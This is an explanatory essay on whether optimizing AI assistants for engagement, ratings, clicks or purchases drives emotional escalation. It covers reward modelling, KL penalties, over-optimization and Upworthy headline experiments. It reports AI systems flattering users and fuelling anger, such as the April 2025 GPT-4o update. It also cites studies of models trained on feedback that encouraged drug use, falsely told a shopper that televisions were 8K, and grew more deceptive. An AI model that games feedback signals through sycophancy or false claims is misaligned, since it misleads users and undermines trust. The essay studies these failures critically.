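# Whether optimizing for engagement or conversion drives AI assistants toward emotional escalation

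## What counts as emotional escalation, and what are assistants rewarded for?

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. OpenAI's ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, and its main rivals include Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Each uses a large language model, a system that produces text piece by piece, and the companies keep adjusting these models long after release. They base some of the adjustments on user behaviour, such as whether people rate an answer well, come back the next day, click a link or buy something. Websites and social media companies used such measures to guide their products long before assistants existed, and critics have accused them of rewarding outrage and panic. It is less obvious that assistants develop the same problem, since people want different things from an assistant than from a news feed,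 and companies that make assistants can measure different things.

Engagement means measured use of a product, such as clicks, messages sent, session length or return visits. Conversion means that a user takes the action a business wants, such as buying, subscribing or donating. A company can optimize an assistant for either, or for something else, such as good ratings, and these goals may not all favour the same tone.

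### Escalation and proportionate warning

Emotional escalation is language that makes a person feel more strongly or more pressed for time than the facts warrant. It is difficult to identify mostly because one has to judge what the facts warrant, and frightening language is sometimes appropriate.

Suppose someone asks an assistant whether to worry about a headache that came on slowly this morning after a bad night's sleep. A calm answer would say that most such headaches pass within a day, that water, rest and an ordinary painkiller usually help, and that a doctor should take a look if it lasts more than a few days or changes. Now suppose another person asks the same question but says the pain went from nothing to the worst of their life in under a minute. The assistant should tell that person something like, "Call an emergency number now. A headache this sudden can mean bleeding around the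 brain." This will scare them, and it should. Telling the first person "This could be a brain bleed. Every minute matters" would be escalation, because their symptoms don't justify the alarm, even though the wording is nearly the same as in the justified warning.

So identifying escalation requires knowing the case, not just counting urgent words. A calmer assistant is also not automatically better, since a soothing reply to the second person could be fatal.

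Often the assistant doesn't know how the headache began. A proportionate answer then tells the user to call for help if the pain peaked within a minute or so, and otherwise to try rest and a painkiller. An escalating answer tends to drop the condition, or to keep it but dwell on the worst case until the reader loses sight of how rare it is. Whether a warning is "warranted" therefore has to depend on what the user has said and how common each cause is, and sensible doctors will sometimes disagree about how strongly to warn. Selling raises the same issue in a simpler form, since "This offer ends tonight" is useful information if it is true.

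### Four forms of escalation

The most familiar form is alarm, which overstates danger or the need to act at once. A second form, amplification, intensifies a feeling the user already has, even when no danger is involved. For example, a user who arrives annoyed leaves furious, or a user with a shaky business idea leaves euphoric. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, went beyond flattery to "fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests, and it shades into amplification when users want to hear that their anger is justified.

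Pressure through affection or guilt relies on the user's relationship with the assistant. The assistant writes as though it would be hurt or disappointed if the user left or refused. Teasers rely on curiosity. The assistant says it has something important to add but withholds it until the user replies, although it could have included it in the same message.

Psychologists often describe a feeling by its valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant it is, and its arousal, which is how calm or agitated the person is. Excitement is pleasant and high in arousal, contentment is pleasant and low, fear is unpleasant and high, and gloom is unpleasant and fairly low. The four forms differ in valence and arousal, roughly as follows.

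| Form | How it might sound to the person with the ordinary headache | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm and urgency | "This could be a brain bleed. Every minute matters." | Unpleasant | High |
| Amplification | "You're right to be furious. Your doctor plainly doesn't care." | Whatever the user's feeling already was | Usually high, but low for despair |
| Affection or guilt | "I'll be worrying about you all evening. Must you go?" | Pleasant for affection, unpleasant for guilt | Low to middling |
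| Teaser | "There's one cause most people never check. Want to hear it?" | Mixed | Middling |

The forms of escalation an experiment detects depend on what it measures. Counting words of fear and anger will catch alarm and much amplification, but will miss clinging affection and teasers almost entirely. Scoring only agitation will miss an assistant that makes a sad user sadder. A finding that some signal rewards warmth shows little about escalation until we know what the warmth does, since a warm reply such as "I'm sorry, that sounds miserable" is a proportionate response to a headache.

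### How an assistant is made

Companies build assistants in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge body of writing that includes calm medical leaflets, tabloid headlines, love letters and sales copy. It can then continue text in any of those styles but has no settled style of its own.

Next, developers fine-tune the model on answers they consider good, some written by people and some by existing models, until it reliably behaves like an assistant. This sets the model's default style.

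The last stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the higher-rated answers more likely. The score that training tries to increase is called the reward signal. People cannot score millions of answers, so developers usually collect a limited set of human judgements and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. Its score serves as the reward signal.

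OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, safe and helpful and whether users like them. The choice and weighting of these signals shape the models' behaviour. Training can change tone without anyone intending it, because if agitated answers score slightly better on some signal, for whatever reason, they become more common.

The process repeats with each update. In the year after GPT-4o's launch in May 2024, OpenAI released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. Each involved new training and often combined many smaller changes that staff had tested separately. Every round gives a small preference in the signals another chance to affect the model's behavior.

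### The signals available

Each signal a company can collect is a proxy for what it wants to know, which is usually whether the assistant helped. Some proxies arrive more often or sooner than others.

| Signal | How often it arrives | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Paid raters | For every answer the company pays someone to judge; cost limits the number | Hours to weeks |
| Thumbs up or down | For a small minority of answers | Seconds |
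| Emoji reactions | For a small minority, and only in apps that offer them | Seconds to minutes |
| Return visits | One yes or no per user per period | A day to a month |
| Clicks | Only where there is something to click, and most people don't | Seconds |
| Purchases | Rarest of all | Minutes to weeks |

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates a particular answer, but only users who feel strongly enough bother to give one, so the ratings don't represent all users. Retention, the share of users who are still active after a set period, covers everyone. But whether someone returns can depend on everything the assistant wrote for them during that period, as well as on exams, holidays or a rival's product launch, so a return visit can't be attributed to a particular answer. Paid raters judge answers to problems they aren't having.

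Advertising produces the fastest commercial numbers. OpenAI's help page for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT*, lists a refresh time of about 15 minutes for views, clicks and click-through rate (clicks divided by the number of times an ad appeared). Purchases happen on the advertiser's site, so advertisers have to report them back. OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026) describes a tracking pixel and a data connection that let them record a purchase, lead or sign-up that follows an ad click.

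A company that receives a thumbs-up on only one answer in a few hundred can still train a reward model to predict which answers would get one, then use it to score any answer instantly. The habits of the few users who rate answers can therefore influence what everyone else reads.

### Training, choosing and monitoring

A company can use the same metric in different ways, most directly by training on it. In the April 2025 update, for example, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI later judged that the update's changes, including this one, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy down.

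A company can also use the metric to choose between finished models. In an A/B test, it shows different versions to randomly chosen users, compares what they do, and releases the version that does better. The metric then determines which tone reaches the public, even if it is never used in training. OpenAI's pre-launch tests measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between two answers side by side, and patterns of use. The April 2025 update did well on these measures. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the users in the test liked it. User approval had therefore favoured the model both in training and at the launch decision, so the test was a poor safeguard against faults introduced by training on approval.

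The mildest use of a metric is monitoring. OpenAI tracked users' trust and how often they dismissed ads during its pilot of ads in ChatGPT, and in March 2026 it reported no effect on trust and few dismissals (*Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). A metric that staff only watch does not influence a model's language. But OpenAI also cited these results as a reason to extend the pilot to more countries, so it was starting to use the metrics to choose what to do as well as to monitor.

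It also matters whether a company is optimizing the wording of answers or something else. Since August 2026, ChatGPT has ranked plugins, which are add-on tools, by whether people keep using them after installation, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026). This ranking optimizes for retention without changing the wording of answers.

### How assistants earn money in late 2026

The metrics a company cares about depend a good deal on who pays it. Under a flat monthly subscription, the company earns money when customers renew, while each extra message uses computing power and brings in no revenue. It therefore has a reason to want customers to come back but little reason to prolong their conversations. Advertising gives it a reason to want more conversations, because each one is another place to show an ad.

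OpenAI now sells both subscriptions and ads. In January, OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) announced ads for adults on the free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan, but not for subscribers to more expensive plans. Testing began in the United States on 9 February. The ads are labeled and appear below the answer. In the test, OpenAI kept them away from topics such as health, mental health and politics, so someone asking about a headache should not have seen one.

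OpenAI's ad business has since grown quickly and moved from charging for views towards charging for results. Advertisers at first paid per thousand views. The Next Web's *OpenAI's ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click* reported that this price fell from $60 to as little as $25 within ten weeks of launch, and that OpenAI was projecting advertising revenue of $2.5 billion for 2026 and $100 billion for 2030. OpenAI then introduced payment per click, and advertisers can now have a campaign optimized for conversions. By the end of August, most campaigns were bidding on clicks or outcomes, and ad revenue was running at $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported totals of 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers.

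OpenAI has promised that ads do not influence answers and that it does "not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." If it keeps these promises, clicks and conversions affect which ad appears under an answer but not the answer itself. Any false urgency that clicks reward would then appear in the advertiser's headline. However, the second promise covers only time spent, which is one of several measures of engagement. In 2025, before making that promise, OpenAI ran A/B tests that looked at patterns of use, among other things.

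In *Claude is a space to think* (February 2026), Anthropic, by contrast, pledged to keep Claude free of ads. It argued that when a user mentions trouble sleeping, an assistant funded by ads has to consider whether the conversation is a chance to sell something, as well as what might be causing the problem. Anthropic also argued that even ads kept separate from the answers create an incentive to make visits longer and more frequent, when the most useful conversation may be a short one. Anthropic makes its money from subscriptions and business contracts and competes with OpenAI, so the argument is also marketing. It is still a sound description of an incentive, but it is not evidence that any assistant's language has changed. The search company Perplexity was also presenting itself as free of ads in the spring.

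Google appears to be moving towards OpenAI's position. *Google planea anuncios en Gemini con datos de chats* (Dergarabedian, 2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found Google's AI division recruiting an engineering director to build advertising into the Gemini app. The job included recognising commercial intent over several turns of a conversation. After the Bureau's reporters asked about it, Google changed the job title but kept the duties. A job listing shows only intent, but the financial motive is plain. *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth* (Southern, 2026) reports that in October Google gave weaker earnings from AI Mode, its conversational form of search, as one reason for slower growth in search revenue.

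Assistants have also begun to make purchases. ChatGPT has offered restaurant bookings since August 2026, and on 13 November OpenAI introduced a wallet that lets a user's "dot", its name for a personal agent, pay for goods or a hotel room. The user first reviews the merchant, items and total, then approves the payment with a fingerprint or face scan. OpenAI's *Nota Keluaran* (2026), a partly Malay edition of its release notes, describes the wallet as rolling out to adult Pro subscribers in the United States. It also covers a tool that lets eligible American online businesses create agents inside ChatGPT to answer customers' questions. Anthropic, too, has expressed interest in having Claude complete purchases, provided the user, not an advertiser, starts the process. When the assistant handles the checkout, its maker no longer depends on an advertiser to report the sale, so purchases are easier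 to collect as a signal.

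## How can a reward for clicks or ratings change an assistant's tone?

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question in many ways. If a hundred people ask about a mild morning headache, perhaps ninety get a calm answer and ten get one that dwells on brain bleeds. Suppose people click on the frightening answers, or rate them highly, slightly more often than the calm ones. After a round of training on those clicks or ratings, more than ten of the next hundred people will get a frightening answer, and each further round will raise that number.

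If this argument is right, the model's tone will drift towards whatever scores well, even if the model has no plan to frighten people. The same process will make it calmer if calm answers score higher, and the argument doesn't establish whether they do.

### How far the tone moves

If training did nothing except maximize reward, the model would end up giving only its highest-scoring answer. This would happen even if the reward captured people's preferences perfectly, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out. Developers therefore usually add a KL penalty, a training term that charges the model for moving away from its starting behaviour. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ.) Training then tries to maximize

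average reward − β × KL divergence from the starting model

where β is the price of change. This problem has an exact solution:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. Physicists know the result as the Boltzmann distribution, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) describes how language-model researchers largely rediscovered it. When β is small, change is penalized only lightly, so small differences in reward have large effects. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

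Suppose 10% of an assistant's answers are initially alarming, and raters prefer the alarming answer in 55% of comparisons with a calm one. Reward models often learn from such comparisons through the Bradley–Terry model, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) also uses. In this model, the chance that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. A 55% preference rate implies a difference of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20.

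If all alarming answers earn one reward and all calm answers earn another, the formula multiplies the odds of an alarming answer by exp(0.20/β). At β = 0.1, this factor is about 7.4, so the odds rise from 1:9 to 7.4:9 and the share of alarming answers rises from 10% to 45%. The table gives the share for other values of β, and for the opposite case in which calm answers win 55% of the time.

| β | Share of alarming answers if alarm wins 55% | Share if calm wins 55% |
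|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 14% | 7% |
| 0.1 | 45% | 1.5% |
| 0.05 | 86% | 0.2% |

Raters who pick the calm answer nine times out of twenty can still end up with an assistant that is alarming most of the time. A company can also produce a large shift through several small updates. Five updates at β = 0.5, each starting from the previous model, raise the share of alarming answers from 10% to 45%, the same as one update at β = 0.1. OpenAI describes starting from a pretrained base model, which would interrupt this compounding but not stop it entirely, because the fine-tuning answers come partly from existing models.

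These figures are idealized. They depend on equal rewards within each group, a reward model that has learned the gap exactly, training that reaches the optimum, and alarm winning 55% of comparisons however common it becomes. The last assumption is doubtful, because people would probably tire of constant alarm. The table is a better guide to the direction of change than to its size.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) drop the assumption of equal rewards and prove that a behaviour becomes more common exactly when the average of exp(reward/β) is higher among the answers that show it than among the rest. (Their β is the inverse of the one used here.) With light training, this amounts to comparing average rewards. With heavy training, a few very high-scoring answers can dominate. Suppose 10% of answers are alarming before training. Nine in ten of these score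 0.1 below the calm answers, and the rest score 0.5 above them. Alarming answers then score slightly lower on average, and at β = 1 their share falls to 9.8%. At β = 0.1 it rises to 63%, and nearly all of them are the high-scoring kind.

Shapira and his co-authors also tested their account on sycophancy. They took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for 30–40% of the questions. They then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the highest-scoring one (a method called best-of-n). As the number of replies grew, sycophancy rose where the reward favoured agreement and fell where it favoured correction. This is good evidence for the mechanism, although the experiment tested agreement rather than alarm.

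### Four conditions

For a reward to escalate an assistant's language in this way, four things have to be true:

1. The model sometimes produces escalated text.
2. Such text raises the measured signal.
3. The training process can detect the difference.
4. No other reward or penalty cancels it.

The formula multiplies old probabilities, so training can't produce an answer whose starting probability is zero, but this probably rules out very little. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took a safety-trained model that behaved well in almost all of their scenarios and trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down from simulated users. Random variation in the model's answers produced some harmful replies, such as encouragement to take drugs, and training amplified them within a few rounds. The researchers had designed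 the simulated users to reward bad advice, so the experiment is little evidence of how real users vote, but it does show that training can amplify harmful replies even when the model rarely gives them at first.

Whether escalated text raises the reward signal has to be measured, and the answer may differ by signal and by emotion. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports, for example, that a model Meta trained to earn heart emojis became more cheerful.

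Some signals need far more data than others to reveal a difference. About 400 comparisons are enough to distinguish a 55% win rate from a coin toss with reasonable confidence. But if alarm raised the share of users who return next month from 50% to 50.5%, a company would need around 80,000 users in each arm of an A/B test to detect it. Han and colleagues warn that retention can be much harder to model than quick reactions. Purchases have a similar problem, which is why Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, trained their advert-writing model on clicks. Buyers could therefore slightly prefer alarming messages without affecting training, because random variation in the data would hide the preference.

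Other rewards can cancel the effect because training adds them together. Suppose clicks give alarming answers 0.2 more reward than other answers, and a separate accuracy signal gives them 0.3 less. The net difference is −0.1, and at β = 0.1 alarm falls from 10% of answers to about 4%. If the company halves the weight on accuracy, the net difference becomes +0.05 and alarm rises to about 15%, although users' taste for it hasn't changed. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for its April 2025 update, saying that new signals weakened an older one that had held sycophancy down.

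### Goodhart's law and over-optimization

Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Clicks may track usefulness reasonably well until an assistant is trained to get them, and then track it badly.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect, called reward over-optimization, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of the labels to train smaller reward models. When they optimized language models against the smaller reward models, the scores from those models kept climbing, while the score from the large one rose at first and then fell.

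Simple formulas fit the curves well. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the true score followed d(a − b·d) for best-of-n and d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning, where a and b are constants fitted to the data. For best-of-n, a determines how fast the score rises at first, b determines how strongly further optimization lowers it, and the score peaks at d = a/(2b). The researchers fitted that formula using up to 1,000 answers per question, and it also predicted the results for up to 60,000.

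Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to optimization pushing answers outside the range the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher well after the extra length stops helping. The same could happen with tone. Suppose raters saw only mild urgency, mostly in replies to people with serious symptoms, and rightly approved of it. A reward model might learn to score urgent wording highly whatever the symptoms. It would then give high scores to urgent replies about ordinary headaches, and even higher scores to panicked ones, though no rater had approved of either.

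In these experiments, a KL penalty worked much like stopping training early. It limited how far the model moved from its starting point but did not improve the true score at a given distance. The researchers caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

The experiment could not measure how far ratings or clicks depart from people's interests. It treated the large reward model's scores as the truth, so it measured only how far a reward model departs from the ratings it imitates. More data can help a reward model match the ratings, but it doesn't bring the ratings closer to people's interests. If people click more on alarming answers, a more accurate click predictor will favour those answers more reliably.

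*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) found that the achievable improvement grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. Once K exceeds about log M, the data can't support moving the model further, and doing so risks over-optimization. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by only about 40%. In tests with a large reward model as judge and up to 300,000 comparisons, the formula explained at least 97% of the variation. It implies that a company training on a scarce signal, such as purchases, should let its model move less than a company with plentiful ratings should. The paper also cites work that found the same rise and fall in methods that don't use a reward model, and work in which combining several reward models reduced the damage.

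### The effect of the time horizon

A reward can score a single reply, a whole conversation or a month of use, and the same sentence may raise one of these scores and lower another. Suppose a false alarm adds two messages to each user's conversation today, but 5% of users discover that it was false and leave. If each of them would have sent another 100 messages that month, the alarm gains two messages per user today but loses five per user later. A reward for today's messages would favour the alarm, but a reward for the month's messages would favour it only if fewer users left, such as 1%.

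A reward measured over a longer period therefore penalizes only the falsehoods that users eventually notice. Someone who buys a bad television usually finds out that it is bad, but someone who rests after a needless warning about a headache, and feels better, may be grateful for the warning.

Which emotions get rewarded also depends on when the response is measured. People click before they see the content, so a reward for clicks can encourage fear or curiosity that the content doesn't justify. They rate a reply after reading it, when relief or encouragement may matter more. A reward for conversation length should favour teasers, guilt about leaving and unresolved worries. A reward for return visits over a month could favour either trust or emotional dependence. These are predictions based on the incentives, and some may be wrong.

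Experimental evidence supports the prediction about ratings. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained a chatbot to advise simulated shoppers who could not see all the products' features themselves. When the shoppers rated the advice immediately, their satisfaction rose throughout training, while the real value of their purchases fell below zero. In one case the chatbot told a customer who wanted an 8K television that two of the models on offer were 8K, when none was. When the evaluator instead saw a simulated outcome of the purchase before rating, satisfaction and real value rose together. This method also did better in a study with human participants. In this experiment, immediate ratings encouraged false reassurance rather than alarm.

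Rewards measured over different time spans can also encourage opposite behavior. Meta's model trained to earn hearts from users sometimes said goodbye too early, because users often leave a heart at the end of a chat. A reward for conversation length would have discouraged that.

Training an assistant on later outcomes is difficult because they are hard to trace to a single reply. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call this a credit-assignment problem and argue that it pushes training back towards quick, plentiful signals. They want companies to offer a mode judged on later outcomes such as regret and progress towards goals. They argue that retention is a poor substitute because it rewards continued use even when a person would be better off using the assistant less.

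Recommender systems have gone further in this direction. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a Pinterest system that trains on signs of later value, such as deeper sessions and the adoption of new interests. The system improved retention measures in A/B tests, but its reward still consists mostly of shorter-term proxies for retention, and the paper leaves return visits for future work.

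### Selection outside training

Choosing between finished models by A/B test can shift an assistant's tone even if the reward contains no engagement measure. The test can only select a tone that at least one candidate already has. But it has no KL penalty, and it responds to the combined effect of everything a model writes, including effects too diffuse for a reward model to learn.

Something like this reportedly happened with OpenAI's April 2025 update. According to The Decoder's summary of a New York Times investigation, daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of success at ChatGPT. A candidate called "HH" internally won the A/B tests because users came back more often, and the team responsible for the model's tone objected that it was too sycophantic. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI attributed the problem to having "focused too much on short-term feedback". That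 explanation is hard to square with the reported test results, because return visits are a longer-term measure than a thumbs-up and the same model did well on both. Tracking users for a few days was evidently not enough to expose the problem.

The problem also began before the update. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of the Times article, reports that company leaders were already receiving strange emails in March from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

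Companies can also choose which models to release based on predicted user feedback. Han and colleagues suggest using their heart predictor, alongside other checks, to block new models that are predicted to earn fewer hearts.

A company can change an assistant's tone more quickly by editing its system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation. These instructions can define a persona, such as a brisk expert or an affectionate friend. OpenAI first responded to the problems with its April update by editing the system prompt late on a Sunday night. It began the full return to the older model on Monday, which took about a day. A company could make a persona more intense just as quickly as OpenAI softened this one. If it tests several wordings and keeps the one with the most clicks or highest ratings, it is again selecting for tone.

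Competition can change an assistant's tone even at a company that ignores engagement data, because the company may lose users to a rival whose assistant happens to be more gripping, and then copy it. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) simulated this kind of pressure by optimizing models to win over audiences of customers, voters and social media users. The models became more persuasive and more deceptive, even when instructed to stay truthful. This is limited evidence of emotional escalation, because the audiences were simulated and deception is a different outcome, although the election models did use more populist rhetoric.

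Users can also press a company directly. Their protests once saved GPT-4o from retirement, and they protested again in early 2026 when OpenAI set a new date of 13 February, partly because they found its successor, GPT-5.2, cold. They were defending a model known for warmth and agreement, so their pressure favoured an affectionate tone over an alarming one. Their influence was limited, and OpenAI kept to its plan. By its count, only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose GPT-4o each day, which Fortune (2026) put at about 100,000 people.

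## Do alarming headlines get more clicks?

Training an assistant on clicks would make it more alarming only if people click on alarming text more than on calm text. The best public evidence on this comes from news websites, which have spent more than a decade showing readers rival headlines and counting the clicks. Researchers have studied Upworthy especially closely. The site began in 2012, became famous for headlines that hinted at a story without giving it away, and drew 80 million visitors in November 2013.

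### How Upworthy tested its headlines

Upworthy's editors usually had to write 25 headlines for a story, and the site tested the most promising few. When someone opened the homepage, software showed them one of these headlines at random and recorded whether they clicked on it. The rest of the page stayed the same. If the picture also stayed the same, any difference in clicks beyond chance had to come from the wording, because each headline was for the same story and was shown over the same period to a similar mix of readers.

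Comparing popular articles with unpopular ones can't separate the effect of a headline's wording from the effect of the article's content. An article about a plane crash may get more clicks than one about gardening because people care more about crashes, even if the headline is calm.

One Upworthy test compared headlines for a piece about a little girl's answers to questions about some cartoons. A headline ending "But It Still Crushed Me" got clicks from 1.10% of the people who saw it, while one with the phrase "Something Incredibly Troubling About The World We Live In" got 0.66%. The sad headline did better than the ominous one, but a single test doesn't establish a pattern.

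The Upworthy Research Archive covers 32,487 of these experiments, from January 2013 to April 2015. It holds only total views and clicks for each version, so nobody can tell who clicked or whether they were glad they did. The archive's curators first released a sample for anyone to explore, then gave a much larger part only to researchers whose analysis plans had passed peer review. This prevented researchers from trying one analysis after another on the main data until something looked interesting.

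Upworthy randomized whole headlines, so researchers need a statistical model to separate the effect of a sad word from that of other differences, such as a longer sentence. The tests also can't show how a plain, informative headline would have done, because Upworthy's editors wrote every version to attract clicks.

### Negative words and frightening words

Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) analysed 12,448 of the experiments in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, covering 53,699 headlines and 205 million views. The average click-through rate was 1.39%. They counted the negative and positive words in each headline using a standard dictionary, which lists 744 negative words, such as "wrong" and "bad", and 620 positive ones, such as "love" and "pretty". They estimated how the share of these words in a headline affected its clicks, allowing for some stories being more interesting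 than others.

In relative terms, each negative word in a headline of average length (about 15 words) raised the click-through rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. At the average rate, 10,000 views produce 139 clicks, and a negative word adds about three more. No reader would notice that difference, but over 205 million views it would add roughly 65,000 clicks, which a publisher might want.

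However, a negative headline need not be alarming. The most common negative words in the data were "wrong", "bad" and "awful", which express disapproval more than danger. Robertson and colleagues therefore used a second dictionary, which sorts words by emotion. They had predicted that anger, fear and sadness would all raise clicks, but only sadness did. Fear and joy words lowered clicks, and anger words had no clear effect.

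For each feature, the table shows how clicks changed when a headline had one standard deviation more of it, which is a typical difference between headlines. The last column applies that change to the average click-through rate.

| More of this in the headline | Change in the odds of a click | Clicks per 10,000 views |
|---|---|---|
| Length | +4.1% | +6 |
| Negative words | +1.5% | +2 |
| Sadness words | +0.7% | +1 |
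| Anger words | No clear effect | – |
| Fear words | −0.7% | −1 |
| Positive words | −0.8% | −1 |
| Joy words | −0.9% | −1 |
| Moral words | −2.4% | −3 |

Headline length affected clicks more than negativity did. Moral language reduced clicks by more than negative language increased them, and negative words increased clicks less in headlines that also contained moral words.

The fear result matters most for alarm. It goes against the popular belief that fear sells, but it needs careful interpretation. The researchers left out headlines with no emotional words and scored the rest by how their emotional words divided among eight emotions. Their model included only four of the eight, so the fear estimate compares headlines that lean towards fear with headlines that lean towards the omitted emotions (trust, surprise, anticipation and disgust), not with neutral headlines. The analysis also didn't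 measure urgency, such as pressure to act tonight, which is the other part of alarm.

A follow-up test could not establish that the effect of anger was negligible, and exploratory analyses linked some blends of emotion, including outrage, to more clicks.

### How well the findings hold up

Counting words is a crude way to measure tone. In a published reply, Upworthy pointed to its old headline "5 times Jimmy Carter proved the haters wrong", which contains two negative words but isn't negative. Upworthy has a reputation to protect, but the objection is fair. Robertson and colleagues had eight people judge a sample of headlines. Their judgements correlated only weakly with the dictionary scores, at about 0.3 for overall sentiment and between 0.22 and 0.30 for the four emotions, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Such random errors usually make an effect look smaller, so the true effect of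 a negative tone may be larger than 2.3%. They also make the results for particular emotions less certain than the narrow margins of error suggest.

A dictionary also can't tell whether a warning is justified, so the Upworthy studies measure emotional wording rather than escalation itself.

Reiss and Roggenkamp (2025), in *A Comment on "Negativity Drives Online News Consumption"*, reproduced the original numbers exactly, then used two large language models to rate how negative or positive each headline was as a whole, instead of relying on a word list. Negative headlines still got more clicks, but positive headlines no longer got fewer, so that part of the original result may have come from the word list. In *Response to Replication Report* (2025), Robertson and colleagues said the replication gave them more confidence that negativity drives consumption "in the Upworthy archive", a narrower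 claim than the title of their original paper.

*Correction to: The Upworthy Research Archive* (2024), by Matias, Munger and colleagues, reported that 7,004 tests, or 22% of the total, had probably not been properly randomized. Upworthy's software assigned headlines at random, but between 25 June 2013 and 10 January 2014 a cache, which stores copies of pages to cope with heavy traffic, seems to have served one version at a time. Readers at different hours may therefore have seen different headlines, and a headline could have won because it ran when more readers were likely to click. The archive's curators advise dropping these tests. They also worked with the researchers behind six peer-reviewed studies that had used the archive, and the Upworthy Research Archive reports that no earlier finding was materially affected.

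### What else wins clicks

Negative wording contributed only a little to an Upworthy headline's success. *Linguistic effects on news headline success* (Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues, 2023) compared 24,333 pairs of headlines that had the same story and picture. It confirmed that negative words help and, like the later replication, found no clear effect of positive words. But words such as "I" and "she" helped more than negative ones. A model using all eleven of the study's wording features picked the winner only 54% of the time, and only 58% among the pairs with the widest gaps in clicks.

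In *The Language That Drives Engagement*, Banerjee and Urminsky (2025) also found that wording affects clicks, but that earlier research and industry advice did not always correctly predict whether a given wording would raise or lower them. Intuitions about what attracts readers, such as the idea that fear does, therefore need testing.

Negativity raises clicks much more when it is aimed at another group. *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption* (2025), an analysis of 43,932 Upworthy headlines, found that negative language alone raised the click rate by 4.3%, language about group identity alone by 5.9%, and the two together by 9.9%. Negativity about out-groups raised it by 14.1%, against 1.6% for negativity about in-groups. At the average click rate, a 14.1% increase would be about 20 extra clicks per 10,000 views. Disparaging a rival group is closer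 to amplifying a grievance than to raising an alarm, and a count of anger words could easily miss it, because a headline can do it without using any.

Language models can learn far more from headlines than these word counts capture. In *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, Jung and An (2026) used a fairly small language model to predict the winners among 2,892 pairs of Upworthy headlines with clearly different click rates. They excluded the period with faulty randomization. When they asked the model which headline it would click, it was right 53.7% of the time, barely better than chance. After they trained it on records of earlier clicks, it was right 86.5% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5, a much more powerful model, was right 72.1% of the time when asked.

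If a certain tone gets more clicks, a reward model can probably detect it, at least in short texts like headlines. Jung and An also found that the untrained model favoured headlines phrased as questions, though questions lowered clicks. A company that asks a language model to guess what users will click may therefore select for a different tone than a company that trains on actual clicks.

### Small effects and training

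How a developer turns clicks into a reward partly determines whether three clicks in 10,000 are enough to change how a model writes.

Suppose 10% of a model's headlines contain a negative word, and a developer trains the model to maximize the log odds of a click, with a KL penalty at β = 0.1. A 2.3% advantage then adds about 0.023 to the reward, and training raises that 10% share to about 12%.

Suppose the developer instead records only which headline won each test and trains a reward model on the winners. In Gligorić and colleagues' data, a headline with a negative word beats an otherwise similar one without it about 54% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this means a negative word adds about 0.18 to a headline's reward, and at the same β the share rises to about 40%.

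The readers are much the same in both cases. But each test pools thousands of them, so a slight leaning in individual readers becomes a more noticeable tendency for one kind of headline to win. Recording only the winner makes a lead of three clicks count as much as a lead of three hundred. The developer could compensate with a larger β, but only after noticing the problem. The calculation also assumes that nothing else in the reward varies with negative words, which is unlikely.

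### When the style wears out

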